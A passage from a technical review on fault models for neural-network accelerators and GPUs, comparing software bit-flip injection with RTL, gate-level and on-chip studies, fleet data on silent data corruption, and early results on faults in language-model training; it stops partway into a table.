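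Ordinary single-bit flips in software-visible values gave failure rates up to 25 times lower than those from the full model. Faults in global control can explain most of a gap this large. Suppose 0.5 percent of ordinary flips cause a failure, and 11.3 percent of all faults hit global control and always cause one. The overall failure rate is then about 11.7 percent, 23 times the rate for ordinary flips alone. The gap would therefore be largest for robust networks, where ordinary flips rarely cause a failure.

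Tyagi and colleagues separated the effects of control faults and reuse. They estimated a network's average accuracy after one transient fault, using the method from *FIdelity* to determine what each fault does. AlexNet lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy with their full model, compared with only 0.7 with uniformly random software flips.

When they assumed that global control flip-flops never fail, the result reversed, and the networks kept slightly more accuracy in the full model than with software flips. This is because a software flip in a weight corrupts every neuron that uses it. Plain software injection therefore overstates reliability by leaving out control faults and understates it by exaggerating how many neurons a wrong weight affects.

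The size of the control effect comes largely from Tyagi and colleagues' assumption that a global control fault causes a crash and leaves no answer. If global control flip-flops are 11.3 percent of the total, this assumption lowers accuracy by roughly a tenth. In their RTL simulations of a systolic array, control flip-flops made up 17 percent of the total, but only about 5 to 7 percent of faults caused a crash. So fewer than half of the control faults can have crashed the array, though the others may still have produced wrong answers.

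They also corrected the assumption that a fault is equally likely to strike any weight or activation. For a single weight or activation in a fully busy accelerator, they calculate:

chance of being struck = layer's share of running time × share of flip-flops that hold this type of value ÷ number of such values in the layer

An early layer of an image network applies few weights to a large input, so each weight stays in the flip-flops for a long time. In YOLOv3, a fault is about 60 times more likely to hit a given weight in the first convolutional layer than one in the twelfth.

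Tyagi and colleagues checked the formula by simulating all of the roughly 2.6 billion possible single-bit faults in one small layer on a 32 × 32 systolic array. They also simulated a sample of 332,000 faults from layers of larger networks. The predicted and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. The largest deviations, about 6 percent, came from fully connected layers that left part of the array idle, and accounting for the idle hardware brought them to within 4 percent. This kind of correction needs only the layer sizes and the composition of the chip, so an ordinary software injector could easily include it.

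### Faults in buffers and in arithmetic circuits

Li, Hari and colleagues had already shown in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017) that the location of a fault matters. The hardware reads a wrong value once from a small register in an arithmetic unit, but may read it many times from a buffer. The researchers had no RTL model, so they matched each line of a software simulator to the hardware that would execute it. For the buffers, they used the published dimensions of Eyeriss, scaled to a newer manufacturing process.

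The table gives the probability that a buffer fault changes the top label, followed by the failure rates. All figures are for 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

| Network | Weight buffers: label changes | Weight buffers: FIT | Global buffer: label changes | Global buffer: FIT | Arithmetic registers: FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 66.37% | 62.74 | 69.70% | 87.47 | 0.84 |
| AlexNet | 3.17% | 3.00 | 0.16% | 0.20 | 0.002 |
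| CaffeNet | 2.87% | 2.71 | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| NiN | 4.13% | 3.90 | 0.03% | 0.04 | 0.004 |

For the network NiN, the weight buffers fail almost 1,000 times as often as the arithmetic registers. Li and colleagues say this is because the buffers hold far more bits and each wrong bit enters many calculations. The gap applies only to buffers without error correction, whereas Tyagi and colleagues assume that ECC or parity bits protect the larger memories. Li and colleagues warn that ECC adds a lot of overhead to small buffers, because the hardware reads only a few bits at a time and each small group needs its own check bits.

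The failure rates in the table exclude control logic, on the grounds that the host computer does most of the scheduling for an accelerator. But 17 percent of NVDLA's flip-flops hold control signals, which contradicts this argument. The rates are therefore probably too low for a complete chip, even if the comparison between buffers and arithmetic registers is right.

The number format had an even larger effect than the choice of network. In a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 bits before the binary point, flipping bit 30 changed CaffeNet's answer in 26.65 percent of trials. With five bits before the point, the same flip changed the answer in 0.22 percent of trials, because bit 30 then represented a much smaller value.

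*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists later estimates alongside the original ones. In the studies that gave a number, between about 0.1 and 1.6 percent of injected errors changed the network's output. Some studies injected errors into flip-flops and memories, others into neuron values after they had been computed, and the number formats also differed. The range supports the view that most single faults are harmless, but it can't show which injection method is more accurate.

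### Many wrong neurons or a few very wrong ones

A fault with a high reuse factor is not necessarily dangerous. Huang and colleagues used MRFI to flip one bit in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-11 for each of 10,000 pictures. The error spread until nearly all neurons in the last layers had wrong values, but accuracy stayed at 76.49 percent after flips in activations and fell only to 76.34 percent after flips in weights.

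The size of the error matters more. He and colleagues examined faults in FP16 image classifiers that corrupted exactly one neuron. The network gave a wrong answer less than 4 percent of the time when the neuron's value changed by at most 100, and over 45 percent of the time when it changed by more than that.

Jonckers and colleagues found the same pattern in the registers of a systolic array. They simulated an 8-bit accelerator at register-transfer level with three small networks. Faults in the 8-bit weight and input registers did little harm, although the array reuses their contents. Faults did the most harm in the 32-bit accumulators, which add up partial sums and affect one output at a time. In the worst cases, accumulator faults changed the network's answer about 25 percent of the time for a simple three-layer network, up to 30 percent for LeNet on small colour photographs, and about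 2.5 percent for LeNet on handwritten digits.

Accumulators are vulnerable because they have many high-order bits and hold their values for a long time. The hardware later shrinks the 32-bit sum to 8 bits by dropping the lowest bits and limiting the result to the range from −128 to 127. If it drops eight bits and the correct result fits that range, a flip in any of the top 17 bits of the finished sum pushes the output to one end of the range. A random flip in the finished 8-bit output is usually much milder, because only one of the eight bits changes the value by 128.

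For this accelerator, flipping bits in 8-bit activations would corrupt the right number of neurons but make the errors too small. A single fault-injection campaign can therefore overestimate how far weight errors spread and underestimate the size of output errors.

### Comparisons with a simulator and a programmable chip

Huang and colleagues present evidence in favour of plain software flips. On the image classifier VGG-16 in FP32, they compared MRFI with Saca-FI, which injects faults into a microarchitectural simulator of a systolic array. When they flipped single bits in random activations, flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the wrong answers in both tools. Accuracy also fell similarly in both as the number of flips increased. They attribute the remaining differences to the accelerator's data flow and to how the compiler arranges the calculation.

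The comparison shows that MRFI can reproduce how damage depends on the bit position and the number of flips. In FP32, however, exponent flips do so much more damage than other flips that almost any bit-flip injector would show the dependence on bit position. Similar curves also don't establish that the predicted failure rate of a chip is right. According to Tonetto and colleagues, microarchitectural models such as Saca-FI represent storage adequately but lack the pipeline registers and control signals of a systolic array. Agreement between the two tools is therefore little evidence about the effects of faults in those parts.

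Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, compared software flips with faults on a real device. AMD's DPU is an accelerator that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit depends on the contents of a configuration memory. Flipping a configuration bit can change the circuit itself until someone reloads the memory. They injected 5,000 faults per network into 14 image classifiers and tested each fault on 500 pictures:

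| Fault | No effect | Only confidence scores change | Up to 10% of labels change | More than 10% change | Hang or crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration bit on the chip | 86.07% | 0.28% | 5.92% | 6.61% | 1.12% |
| Weight bit in software | 0.13% | 50.14% | 24.51% | 25.22% | 0% |
| Activation bit in software | 22.76% | 58.02% | 12.68% | 6.54% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection tends to underestimate the impact of faults. This is true among faults that had any effect, where 47 percent of configuration faults on the chip changed more than a tenth of the labels, compared with 25 percent of weight faults and 8 percent of activation faults. Among all injected faults, however, weight flips caused such damage almost four times as often as configuration faults. Many configuration faults had no effect, often because the flipped bit controlled nothing that the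 accelerator used.

The hardware faults were also similarly severe across the 14 networks, while the effect of software flips varied widely. Choosing a network for its resistance to software flips might therefore give little protection against configuration faults.

The experiment changed several things at once. The chip used INT8 numbers and the software used FP32, where a flipped exponent bit can produce enormous values. The configuration faults also persisted through all 500 pictures, so they resemble manufacturing defects more than particle strikes in a flip-flop.

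Vacca and Buccellato (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Software-Based Fault Injection Platform for DNN Accelerators*, report a similar gap for an open-source accelerator on an FPGA. On small colour photographs, 15.24 percent of configuration faults caused a misclassification, compared with 6.32 percent of software flips in weights. When they modelled a permanently stuck bit in one unit of the systolic array, the figure rose to 60.29 percent. These hardware faults also lasted longer than transient faults, so the gap does not measure how wrong the bit-flip model is for transient faults.

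### Simulating only the part that fails

Tonetto and colleagues avoid translating hardware faults into software errors altogether. Their tool, ENFOR-SA, sends the affected piece of a calculation to an RTL model of the Gemmini systolic array:

1. The network runs in PyTorch until it reaches the chosen layer.
2. The tool cuts out one tile of the layer's matrix multiplication and passes its inputs and weights to the simulated array.
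3. It flips one bit in one register during one clock cycle, and the simulation finishes the tile.
4. PyTorch puts the result back into the layer's output and runs the rest of the network.

The tool takes only about 6 percent longer than software-only injection, but it produced exactly the same faulty matrices as HDFIT, an established tool that inserts extra code throughout the hardware description.

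Tonetto and colleagues also report that ENFOR-SA is on average 569 times faster than simulating the complete chip at RTL. They measured this on one layer, the first convolution of ResNet50, and averaged over five array sizes. With an 8 × 8 array, simulating the complete chip took 1 hour and 16 minutes, and simulating the array alone took 5.86 seconds. Both simulations ran the whole layer at RTL, so the speedup comes only from leaving out the processor, memories and other parts around the array. Simulating one tile instead of a whole layer saves more time.

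The RTL model showed that the effect of a fault depends on where in the array it occurs, a difference that software cannot represent. In the tested mode, each unit keeps its partial sum while weights move from left to right. A weight that goes wrong in an early column passes through more units, so it is more likely to be multiplied by a non-zero input and corrupt an output.

Faults in one control signal were most serious in the upper rows. The signal makes a unit replace its partial sum with the one from the unit above. If it switches on at the wrong time, the error travels down the column and corrupts every unit below. A designer who can protect only some units could start with the upper rows.

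Tonetto and colleagues injected faults into ten networks, both in RTL and in software, and compared how often the top label changed. On average, software flips changed it in 2.98 percent of cases and RTL faults in 0.55 percent, a ratio they report as 5.3. Two vision transformers raise the ratio considerably, and it is about 2.9 for the eight convolutional networks alone.

Part of the difference comes from what the two percentages count. Every software flip starts as a visible error, while many RTL faults disappear inside the array. If the hardware masked the same share of faults for every network, a single correction factor would solve the problem. The results for individual networks rule this out:

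| Network | Software flips | RTL faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T (vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |

GoogLeNet and ResNeXt64 look about equally vulnerable under software injection, but GoogLeNet is about three times as vulnerable under RTL injection. DeiT-T looks far worse than MobileNetV2 in software but slightly better at RTL. Software injection can therefore mislead even an engineer who only wants to know which of two networks is more robust.

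Tonetto and colleagues found software flips too pessimistic, while *FIdelity* found them up to 25 times too optimistic, probably because the two studies covered different faults and failures. Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the array and its local control signals, and counted only changed labels as failures. *FIdelity* included global control logic, which caused the largest share of NVDLA's failures, and counted hangs as well. Tyagi and colleagues also found software flips slightly too pessimistic when they left out global control faults.

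## Manufacturing and ageing defects: stuck wires and late signals

Operators of large data centres generally attribute the silent data corruption (SDC) they find to lasting defects rather than particle strikes. A cracked wire or a worn transistor can make a chip produce errors for months.

Factories test every chip, but rarely for more than several minutes, because longer tests cost too much. A defective chip that passes is called a test escape. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's fleet that about 5,000 chips in a million are test escapes and about 1,000 in a million cause silent data corruption. The industry target for test escapes is 100 to 500 in a million.

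Some chips work at first and develop faults later. In an early-life failure, a weak structure breaks down within weeks or months. Wear takes longer, as electric charge becomes trapped in a transistor's insulating layer and slows the transistor, or as current gradually displaces the metal atoms in a wire.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) traced when 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance first produced an SDC. A quarter did so in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent after about a year. They attribute the late cases to wear, and the manufacturer's analysis points to electrical resistance that drifts under heavy use. However, a defect present from the start can also go unnoticed for a year if few inputs trigger it.

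### A stuck wire and a late signal

In a stuck-at fault, one wire always reads 0 or always reads 1. In a delay fault, the wire still works, but its signal arrives too late. At a clock rate of one gigahertz, each stage of a processor has one nanosecond to finish. If a signal normally needs 0.95 nanoseconds and a defect adds 0.1, the flip-flop at the end of the wire records its input before the new value arrives, so it stores the old value.

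The following example shows one wire over five clock ticks. The wire carried a 0 before the first tick.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 | Wrong at ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| Always one tick late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 4, 5 |
| One transient flip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

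Whether either defect causes an error depends on the data. A stuck wire causes an error only when the correct value differs from the stuck one, and a late signal only when the value changes. Many signals are late only for certain inputs. For example, adding 1 to 01111111 sends a carry through seven positions, which takes time, while adding 1 to 01111110 changes only the last bit.

Delay faults also depend on operating conditions. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower supply voltage and usually when they are hot, and a faster clock gives them less time to switch. A chip can therefore work at one permitted combination of voltage, temperature and frequency and fail at another. Mitra and colleagues mention such marginal defects as a suspected reason why faulty chips pass factory tests, since no factory can test every combination. *Special Session* (2021) points out that even a healthy accelerator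 can miss its timing when a sudden load makes the supply voltage drop.

*Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) studies only stuck-at faults. It excludes timing faults in multiply-accumulate units because a slower clock or a wider timing margin can fix them. This is reasonable for defects found at the factory, but not for defects that escape testing, because no one knows to make those adjustments.

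Engineers can also work around a stuck unit once they have located it. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) used gate-level simulation to show that even a very low rate of faults greatly reduced the accuracy of a TPU-like accelerator. Bypassing the faulty units and retraining the network took about 12 minutes per chip for AlexNet. The accelerator then tolerated fault rates of up to 50 percent, with accuracy falling by 0.1 percent for a speech network and 8 percent for AlexNet.

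### Why one defect gives different answers

Even a wire that is permanently stuck can produce errors that come and go. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, simulated a small open-source processor at register-transfer level (RTL) and fixed one control signal at 1. The signal tells the next instruction that its first operand is ready. Their program loaded two numbers from memory and multiplied them twice:

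1. The first multiplication started before the load had finished, because the stuck signal wrongly reported that the operand was ready. It used zero instead of the loaded number.
2. The second multiplication started after the load had finished and gave the correct product.

The same instruction with the same inputs thus gave two different answers on the same faulty hardware. Repeating a calculation can reveal even a permanent defect, because the defect may affect the two attempts differently.

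Vavelidou and colleagues then ran tests on more than 3,000 suspect servers at Google and found errors on 100 of them. Among the servers they analysed, only one reproduced its errors when the test was a single instruction. The others did so only with longer sequences, sometimes whole programs. A single defect often affected several types of instruction, with error rates that differed by up to a factor of a million.

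*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of heat on faulty processors at Alibaba. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, which is within its normal range, and days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors examined closely, errors became exponentially more frequent as the temperature rose. One faulty core failed only when its neighbours were busy, because the cores shared a cooling device.

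Wang and colleagues also found more errors when a program used the defective instruction more often, even at nearly constant temperature. Vavelidou and colleagues dispute that frequency of use is a good predictor of errors. On their servers, the sequence of instructions around the defective one mattered more. They had many more defective machines to compare, and their method identifies the defective instruction directly, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly had to infer it from which tests failed.

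### Faulty chips in service

Alibaba tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 3.61 in ten thousand caused silent data corruption (SDC). Google estimates about 10 in ten thousand. Differences in testing may explain the gap as much as differences in the chips do, since neither company's tests find every defect.

Meta has reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these processors occasionally computed a file size as zero, which made a database lose files. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) describes how the company searches for such faults. One method takes machines out of service for testing, and another runs tests alongside ordinary work.

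A defective chip fails far more often than it would from radiation alone. Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing on defective processors, or about one every 51 days. The median for defective machine-learning accelerators running training jobs was 916,000. The car standard's limit is 10 failures per billion hours.

Evidence from GPUs also points to permanent faults. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed SDC incidents on 13 GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language-model training at ByteDance. It classifies every incident as a permanent fault that recurs on the same device. Eighteen incidents are too few to rule out transient faults, but they suggest that a fault model for data-centre training should begin with defective chips. SDC also occurs on GPUs from makers other than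 NVIDIA. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the failures that Meta's engineers had to resolve on AMD GPUs.

In 2025 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, published a white paper on silent data corruption in AI. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, its authors include experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

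### Twenty-five thousand silent corruptions in a simulated GPU

Fleet reports show how often defective chips occur, but rarely how a given defect changes the numbers in a GPU. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated these changes at gate level. They used a model of a production data-centre GPU, reduced to two processor blocks, with error correction active in the caches and memory.

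Tung and colleagues wrote 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each run one operation (addition, multiplication, combined multiply-add or matrix multiplication) in one number format. The inputs were pseudo-random numbers or standard test patterns. Each simulation contained one stuck-at fault in the logic of the processor blocks. The researchers first discarded faults that the inputs could not trigger, which for a typical benchmark cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. The results therefore do not directly estimate how likely a random defect is to do harm.

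The simulations took over three million simulator hours, or more than 340 years on a single simulator. About 25,000 runs ended in SDC and 28,000 in a hang or a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

| What the wrong value had become | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid number (an ordinary bit flip, in one or more bits) | 48.31% |
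| Plus infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN, the code for "not a number" | 0.39% |
| Minus infinity | 0.13% |

These shares are calculated over values rather than faults, so one fault that corrupted a large output counts for more than thousands of faults that each corrupted a few values. The average silent case contained 24,000 wrong values.

The damage depended on where the defect was. Faults in control units often spoiled 20 to 75 percent of a processor block's output and mostly left zeros. Faults in caches and data buffers also affected many values, but mostly turned them into other valid numbers. Faults in arithmetic units and tensor cores spoiled fewer values each, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so contain most of the possible defects.

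For every hardware unit, single-bit errors made up at most 40 percent of the ordinary bit flips. Many wrong values had an intermediate number of flipped bits. Low-order bits flipped most often and exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits that compute the exponent.

A software-level bit flip at a random position thus changes fewer bits than these defects do, but it hits the exponent more often. In an FP32 number, a bit chosen uniformly at random is an exponent bit a quarter of the time.

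The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory. A GPU assigns neighbouring results to the threads of a warp, and several threads share each piece of hardware. If a defect affects every sixteenth result, the errors might fall at addresses such as 5, 21 and 37. Tung and colleagues found intervals of 16 for tensor cores, 8 or 16 for the circuit that handles cache misses, 4 for FP32 arithmetic units and 2 for one of the control units. An injector that picks elements independently would scatter the errors.

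Individual defects can differ from these averages. In *LLM-PRISM*'s simulations of NVIDIA's H100, a stuck output bit in a multiply-add unit left most results correct but made a few very wrong. A stuck bit in a cache line corrupted an entire row of a matrix, mainly in the high-order bits.

### Why Alibaba's processors mostly flipped one bit

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that 72 to 98 percent of the errors they counted in their defective processors had exactly one wrong bit, depending on the data type.

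Part of the difference comes from which errors they counted. For each combination of processor and test, they counted flipped bits only in errors that matched a bit pattern accounting for more than 5 percent of that combination's errors. This filter keeps the errors from a defect that flips the same bit every time, but it may exclude a defect that flips a different group of bits each time, even if that defect causes thousands of errors. The share of errors with a recurring pattern ranged from zero to about 96 percent across the combinations they chart, so the filter could remove a large part of the data.

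The defects also differ. Alibaba's chips had passed the manufacturer's tests, while the simulated faults include many that factory tests would catch. Wang and colleagues left out the eight processors whose caches or shared-memory operations gave inconsistent results, whereas Tung and colleagues included cache and control circuits. A matrix multiplication adds many products before writing its result, so one defect can enter a sum several times and change several bits. Wang and colleagues studied ordinary processors, while Tung and colleagues studied a GPU.

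As in the other study, Wang and colleagues found that the highest bits of a number rarely flip. For FP32, about 80 percent of the errors changed the value by less than 5 percent, compared with about 62 percent for single flips at uniformly random positions. For 32-bit integers, however, 40 percent of the errors were larger than the correct value, because flipping even a low-order bit causes a large relative change in a small integer.

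Neither set of percentages applies to every chip. The single-bit model may describe many defects in a processor's arithmetic units well, but the gate-level data are evidence against using it for a whole GPU.

### How control defects change a program

Zeros in the output show that a control fault caused damage, but not how it did so. In *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023) traced such faults from individual gates to program instructions. Using the open model of NVIDIA's old G80, they simulated the warp scheduler, the fetch unit (which collects the next instruction) and the decoder (which interprets it) at gate level.

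The scheduler is about as large as one FP32 arithmetic unit, and the other two control units are less than a tenth of that size. Every instruction passes through all three, while the arithmetic unit is active only 10 to 40 percent of the time, so Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues expect the control units to wear out sooner.

They tested about 50,000 stuck-at faults with instructions from 14 programs:

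| Unit | Never triggered | Masked inside the unit | Hardware hang | Wrong instruction behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp scheduler | 35.9% | 30.0% | 3.6% | 30.5% |
| Fetch unit | 26.9% | 24.5% | 1.2% | 47.4% |
| Decoder | 26.0% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 49.3% |

The faults in the last column produced 13 types of error, such as a wrong operation, a wrong register or a wrong set of active threads. Some defects, up to 14.9 percent of those in the scheduler, caused different types of error depending on the instruction.

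To test whole programs, the researchers built a tool that injects these errors on a real GPU. It repeats the error whenever the program uses the part of the chip assumed to be defective. For example, to imitate a defect that disables thread 0, the tool gives that thread the index of thread 8. Two threads then compute element 8 and none computes element 0, so the program may finish normally with one result missing.

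The experiment covered 15 programs, including LeNet and YOLOv3, with 1,000 injections for each program and type of error:

| Error | Average outcome |
|---|---|
| Wrong operation, register or constant | DUE in 87 to 95% of cases |
| Wrong branch condition | SDC in 38% |
| Wrong threads active | SDC in 61% |
| Wrong warps active | SDC in 54% |
| Wrong thread blocks active | SDC in 34%, DUE in 57% |
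| Wrong memory or execution lane | Mostly DUE, with SDC in about 20% |

On average, 84.2 percent of the injected errors affected the outcome, and for YOLOv3 and LeNet most error types nearly always did. A single flipped activation usually has no effect on the outcome in such networks, but a defect that recurs in every layer has many more chances to affect it.

These averages imply that only about a quarter of injected errors caused SDC, so the 45 percent in the paper's abstract probably refers to the errors in branching and thread management. The experiment also injected equal numbers of every error type, although some types are much rarer in the gate-level results, so the differences between units are more informative than any overall average. Fetch-unit defects caused DUEs in over 90 percent of cases and decoder defects in about 70 percent, whereas scheduler defects more often caused SDC.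 As with the other G80 results, the exact percentages may not hold for current GPUs.

### Can stuck wires stand in for late signals?

Both gate-level studies used only stuck-at faults, but evidence from data centres suggests that many real defects are marginal. Timing problems are the major source of SDC in processors, according to earlier work by Intel, Auburn University and the University of Athens that Tung and colleagues mention. Tung and colleagues chose stuck-at faults because commercial simulators generally do not support more accurate models. They argue that the error pattern depends mainly on the wiring between the defect and the output, which is the same whether a wire is stuck or its signal is late.

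Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a description of defects. They cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, factory tests catch over 90 percent of the defective chips they detect by luck. These chips fail the tests for a reason that the tests' fault model does not describe.

Both positions can be right, because the argument about wiring concerns what happens after a wire has carried a wrong value. The argument makes the address intervals plausible for delay faults too, but it does not establish how often a delay fault causes an error or which inputs trigger it. The share of each bit pattern may also change, because late signals appear mainly on the longest paths through a circuit, while Tung and colleagues placed their stuck-at faults uniformly across the logic.

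Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. Where the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs lay in certain numerical ranges. Lei and colleagues estimate the error rate at two in a billion. This is presumably the rate per computed element, because even one error in 920,000 repetitions would be about one in a million. A wire stuck at 0 or 1 in the arithmetic circuit would normally cause errors far more often. The errors were also much larger than the typical ones in the gate-level study.

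Zheng and colleagues replayed, on each defective GPU, the workload that had exposed the defect and counted how often the GPU produced a wrong tensor. Some GPUs did so on every replay, while others did so as rarely as once in a hundred million.

The high share of zeros in the gate-level study also needs careful interpretation, because the micro-benchmarks started with an output memory full of zeros, so a thread that failed to write its result left a zero behind. In a running network, that memory often still holds numbers from an earlier calculation, and a failed write would leave one of those instead. This matters because in the earlier injection experiments on YOLOv3, writing zeros across a warp did far less harm than writing random values.

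Micro-benchmarks also do not show how an error affects a network's output. Real networks process numbers with a particular distribution, often with many zeros, and later layers can reduce or amplify an error. Tung and colleagues measured wrong values in memory but did not measure whether these led to wrong labels or words.

### What a check for NaN would catch

Software often looks for hardware errors by checking for NaN and infinity, which a healthy network rarely produces. Tung and colleagues conclude from the 1.01 percent share that such checks may catch only a small fraction of SDCs.

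They explain the low share of infinities and NaNs by noting that these values need a 1 in every exponent bit, which they describe as many flips away from typical values. But any FP32 number from 1 up to 2 already has a 1 in every exponent bit except the top one, so flipping that one bit produces infinity or NaN. Their other explanation, that faults rarely disturb the exponent circuits, is more convincing.

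The 1.01 percent is also a share of wrong values, and a single NaN is enough for a check to raise an alarm. If the special values were spread evenly, nearly every case with 24,000 wrong values would contain some. They are probably concentrated in certain cases, especially those with tensor-core faults, but the published shares are not enough to work out how many cases a check would catch.

Most of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues confirmed in the field did not trigger the training software's alarms for NaN and infinity. A fault-injection campaign with uniform bit flips would probably make these alarms look more effective than they are, because it flips the top exponent bit too often.

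### An injector that follows the measured patterns

Tung and colleagues turned their statistics into a template for software fault injection. It works on the finished output of an operation:

1. Choose the hardware unit that contains the defect, and look up its error statistics for the operation and number format in use.
2. Arrange the output tensor as one long list and divide it into chunks that match the warp. Use the unit's address pattern to choose which positions in each chunk go wrong.
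3. For each wrong position, draw the type of corruption: zero, NaN, infinity or an ordinary bit flip.
4. For an ordinary flip, draw the number and positions of the bits from the unit's measured distribution, and invert them.

Suppose the defect is in a tensor core and its errors repeat every 16 elements. The injector might select positions 5 and 21 in a chunk of 32, set the first value to zero, invert bits 3, 4 and 9 of the second, and then move on to the next chunk. This takes little more computation than flipping one bit, but it requires error statistics that only someone with the chip's design can produce.

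Tung and colleagues did not test whether their proposed template predicts the errors a network makes on defective hardware. The bit patterns are not settled either. *LLM-PRISM* comes from many of the same researchers, yet its injector gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns.

The steps also describe only one operation. To imitate a permanent defect, the injector has to keep the same unit faulty throughout the run and corrupt the operations that run on it. *LLM-PRISM* adds an activation probability for this purpose. At each training step, the injector draws a random number to decide whether the defect causes an error. A probability of 1 represents a defect that always causes an error, and a much smaller one represents a marginal defect.

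Independent draws spread errors evenly over time. Alibaba's processor with the 59 °C threshold would instead fail repeatedly while it was hot and then work correctly for days. An injector could imitate this by keeping the defect on or off for long periods at a time, but choosing realistic periods would require temperature and error records from defective machines.

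## Language-model training: how the fault model changes the verdict

Silent data corruption (SDC) has disrupted the training of large language models. Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3's 54-day training run to SDC, and Google estimated that an SDC event affected its Gemini models every one to two weeks, as Altenbernd and colleagues recount. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so its rate was one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 1.9 million for the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues confirmed at ByteDance. Both rates exclude corruption that went unnoticed.

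In some fault-injection experiments, language-model training recovers within a few steps, and in others it collapses. The assumed faults range from one flipped bit in one step to a defect that corrupts every step, so part of the difference in results may come from the fault model.

### How a wrong number reaches the weights

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text, and the loss measures how poor the predictions were. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make prediction as uncertain. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change the weight to lower the loss. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. When many GPUs train one model, they usually process different text and average their gradients before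 the weights are adjusted.

Activations and gradients disappear after each step. A one-off flip in one of them can do lasting harm only through the weights or the optimizer's memory. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

m becomes β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v becomes β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

change in the weight is proportional to m ÷ √v

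With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a weight whose gradient is normally 1, m ÷ √v is also 1. If a fault turns one gradient into 1,000, that step is 3.2 times too large. A hundred steps later, m has returned to about 1, but √v is still about 30, so the weight moves at 3 percent of its normal speed.

Most training software limits such damage by clipping. If the overall size of the gradients (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a threshold, often 1, the software scales them all down together. A corrupted gradient can still do harm after clipping. In a model with 60 million weights and an overall gradient size of 1, a typical gradient is about 0.00013. The corrupted gradient can still be thousands of times larger than that, while the correct gradients shrink to almost nothing.

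Altenbernd and colleagues also found that when the overall size of the gradients becomes infinite, clipping multiplies every finite gradient by zero. The optimizer then continues in its old direction, and the model learns nothing from the batch. In data-parallel training, one faulty GPU could therefore waste the work of thousands of others.

### One flip, and the same flip repeated

The largest campaigns use one-off faults. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, injected transient faults into forward passes, gradients and optimizer states. *LLM-PRISM* reports that their campaign made more than 300,000 runs in more than 5,000 hours, or about a minute per run. Such short runs can show whether training crashes or recovers from a disturbance, but not how a small bias affects a full training run.

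In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) made over 13 million inference runs with transient faults in weights and neurons. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, these runs showed that random flips damaged output quality more than earlier work had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient. An error during inference can affect later tokens because the model stores and reuses intermediate results from earlier ones. Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after a fault. Reloading the model restores its weights after a fault during inference, whereas training can build an error into them.

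Altenbernd and colleagues tested what repetition adds. Their tool flips a bit in an input register just before a tensor-core instruction runs on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, and restores the register afterwards. They trained a model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps, using ten random starting points. In one group of experiments they kept the bit and the affected matrix multiplication the same, and varied only how often the flip occurred or how long it lasted. The perplexities in this table are calculated from their losses:

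| Steps with the flip | Loss | Perplexity |
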